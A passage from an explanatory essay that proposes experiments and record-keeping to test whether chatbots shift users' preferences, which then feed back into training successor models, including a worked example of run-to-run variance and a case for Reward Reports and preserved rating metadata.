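The table still doesn't identify a cause. To find one, the developer would need to randomly assign people to different chatbots and separate the results by assigned chatbot. Outsiders could try the method with published reward models, but they might not know whether the raters had used a chatbot trained with any of those models.

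### Training the successor twice

The remaining step is to find out whether changed preferences produce a different model. A developer could start from one base model and give each copy the same preference training with a different set of comparisons:

- comparisons from before the release
- comparisons from people who spent several months with a version that writes plain paragraphs
- comparisons from people who spent the same months with a version that writes lists

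The developer would assign people to the two versions at random. Raters would judge the same pairs of answers under the same instructions. Every set of judgments would be the same size, since a successor trained on more data might differ for that reason alone.

Suppose the successor trained on list-readers' choices writes more lists than the one trained on paragraph-readers' choices. Because people were assigned at random, the developer can conclude that the earlier chatbot changed their choices, and the developer itself put those choices into the training data. The only planned difference between the successors is which people supplied the data, so this would be a complete loop. Comparing both groups' choices with the set collected before the release shows how far they have moved from the original tastes.

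Two training runs can differ by chance even with identical data. Suppose one successor uses lists in 62% of its answers and the other in 58%, but repeated runs on the same data typically vary by 3 points. One run of each isn't enough to establish a difference. With five runs of each, the standard error of the difference between the averages is about 1.9 points, so a 4-point gap would be reasonably good evidence that the successors differ by more than chance.

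The size of the effect is hard to predict from the choices alone. If the chatbot moves its users' choices by 3 points and those users supply 40% of the comparisons, the average in the training data moves by only 1.2 points. Training might erase such a small change or exaggerate it, as Juzek and Ward suspect happened with people's slight preference for words such as "delve".

Academics could run a small version of this experiment with an open model and a few hundred volunteers. A positive result would show that a loop can happen, but not that one has affected ChatGPT or Claude. To test one of its own successor models, a laboratory would have to repeat that model's preference training, replacing the newer human comparisons with older ones. It would also have to replace any AI judges or synthetic data that the newer preferences had shaped. The base model would still have been trained on text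 from the web, so the experiment would miss any influence from that text.

### Records that laboratories would have to keep

Gilbert and colleagues proposed a partial solution in 2022, called Reward Reports. Developers would record which feedback a system uses, which performance measures they considered and why they chose its rewards. They would update the report as they learned how the system behaved after release, and outside auditors could check it. A chatbot's report could confirm that users' ratings enter training, but measuring their effect would take more detailed records.

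For each comparison, a laboratory would need to keep both answers, the choice, the date, the instructions, and the model versions that produced the answers. It should also record whether the choice came from a paid rater, an ordinary user or an AI judge. A random identifier for each person would let researchers account for repeated choices by the same person without learning anyone's name. The laboratory should also ask paid raters which chatbots they use and whether they used one while rating.

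Researchers would also need to know which version each user had, for how long, and whether it was assigned at random. If a company deletes the link between a rating and the user's earlier exposure, nobody can later compare heavy users with light ones. The company would have to keep its old policies and reward models usable, and record which comparisons trained each one and how much weight they had.

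Much of this data is sensitive, but a laboratory wouldn't have to publish it. Outside researchers could write the analysis in advance, have the laboratory run it on its own computers, and receive only the totals. Some studies also need little personal information. In the search experiment, for example, Powermeter never stored what people searched for or which websites they visited.

Laboratories could easily publish some records, such as release dates, the proportion of comparisons collected after the previous release, and the results of judging the same secret pairs each year. Judgements from before a release are the most urgent to collect, because a laboratory can rerun an old model if it has kept the files but can't later ask people what they preferred before they had used it.
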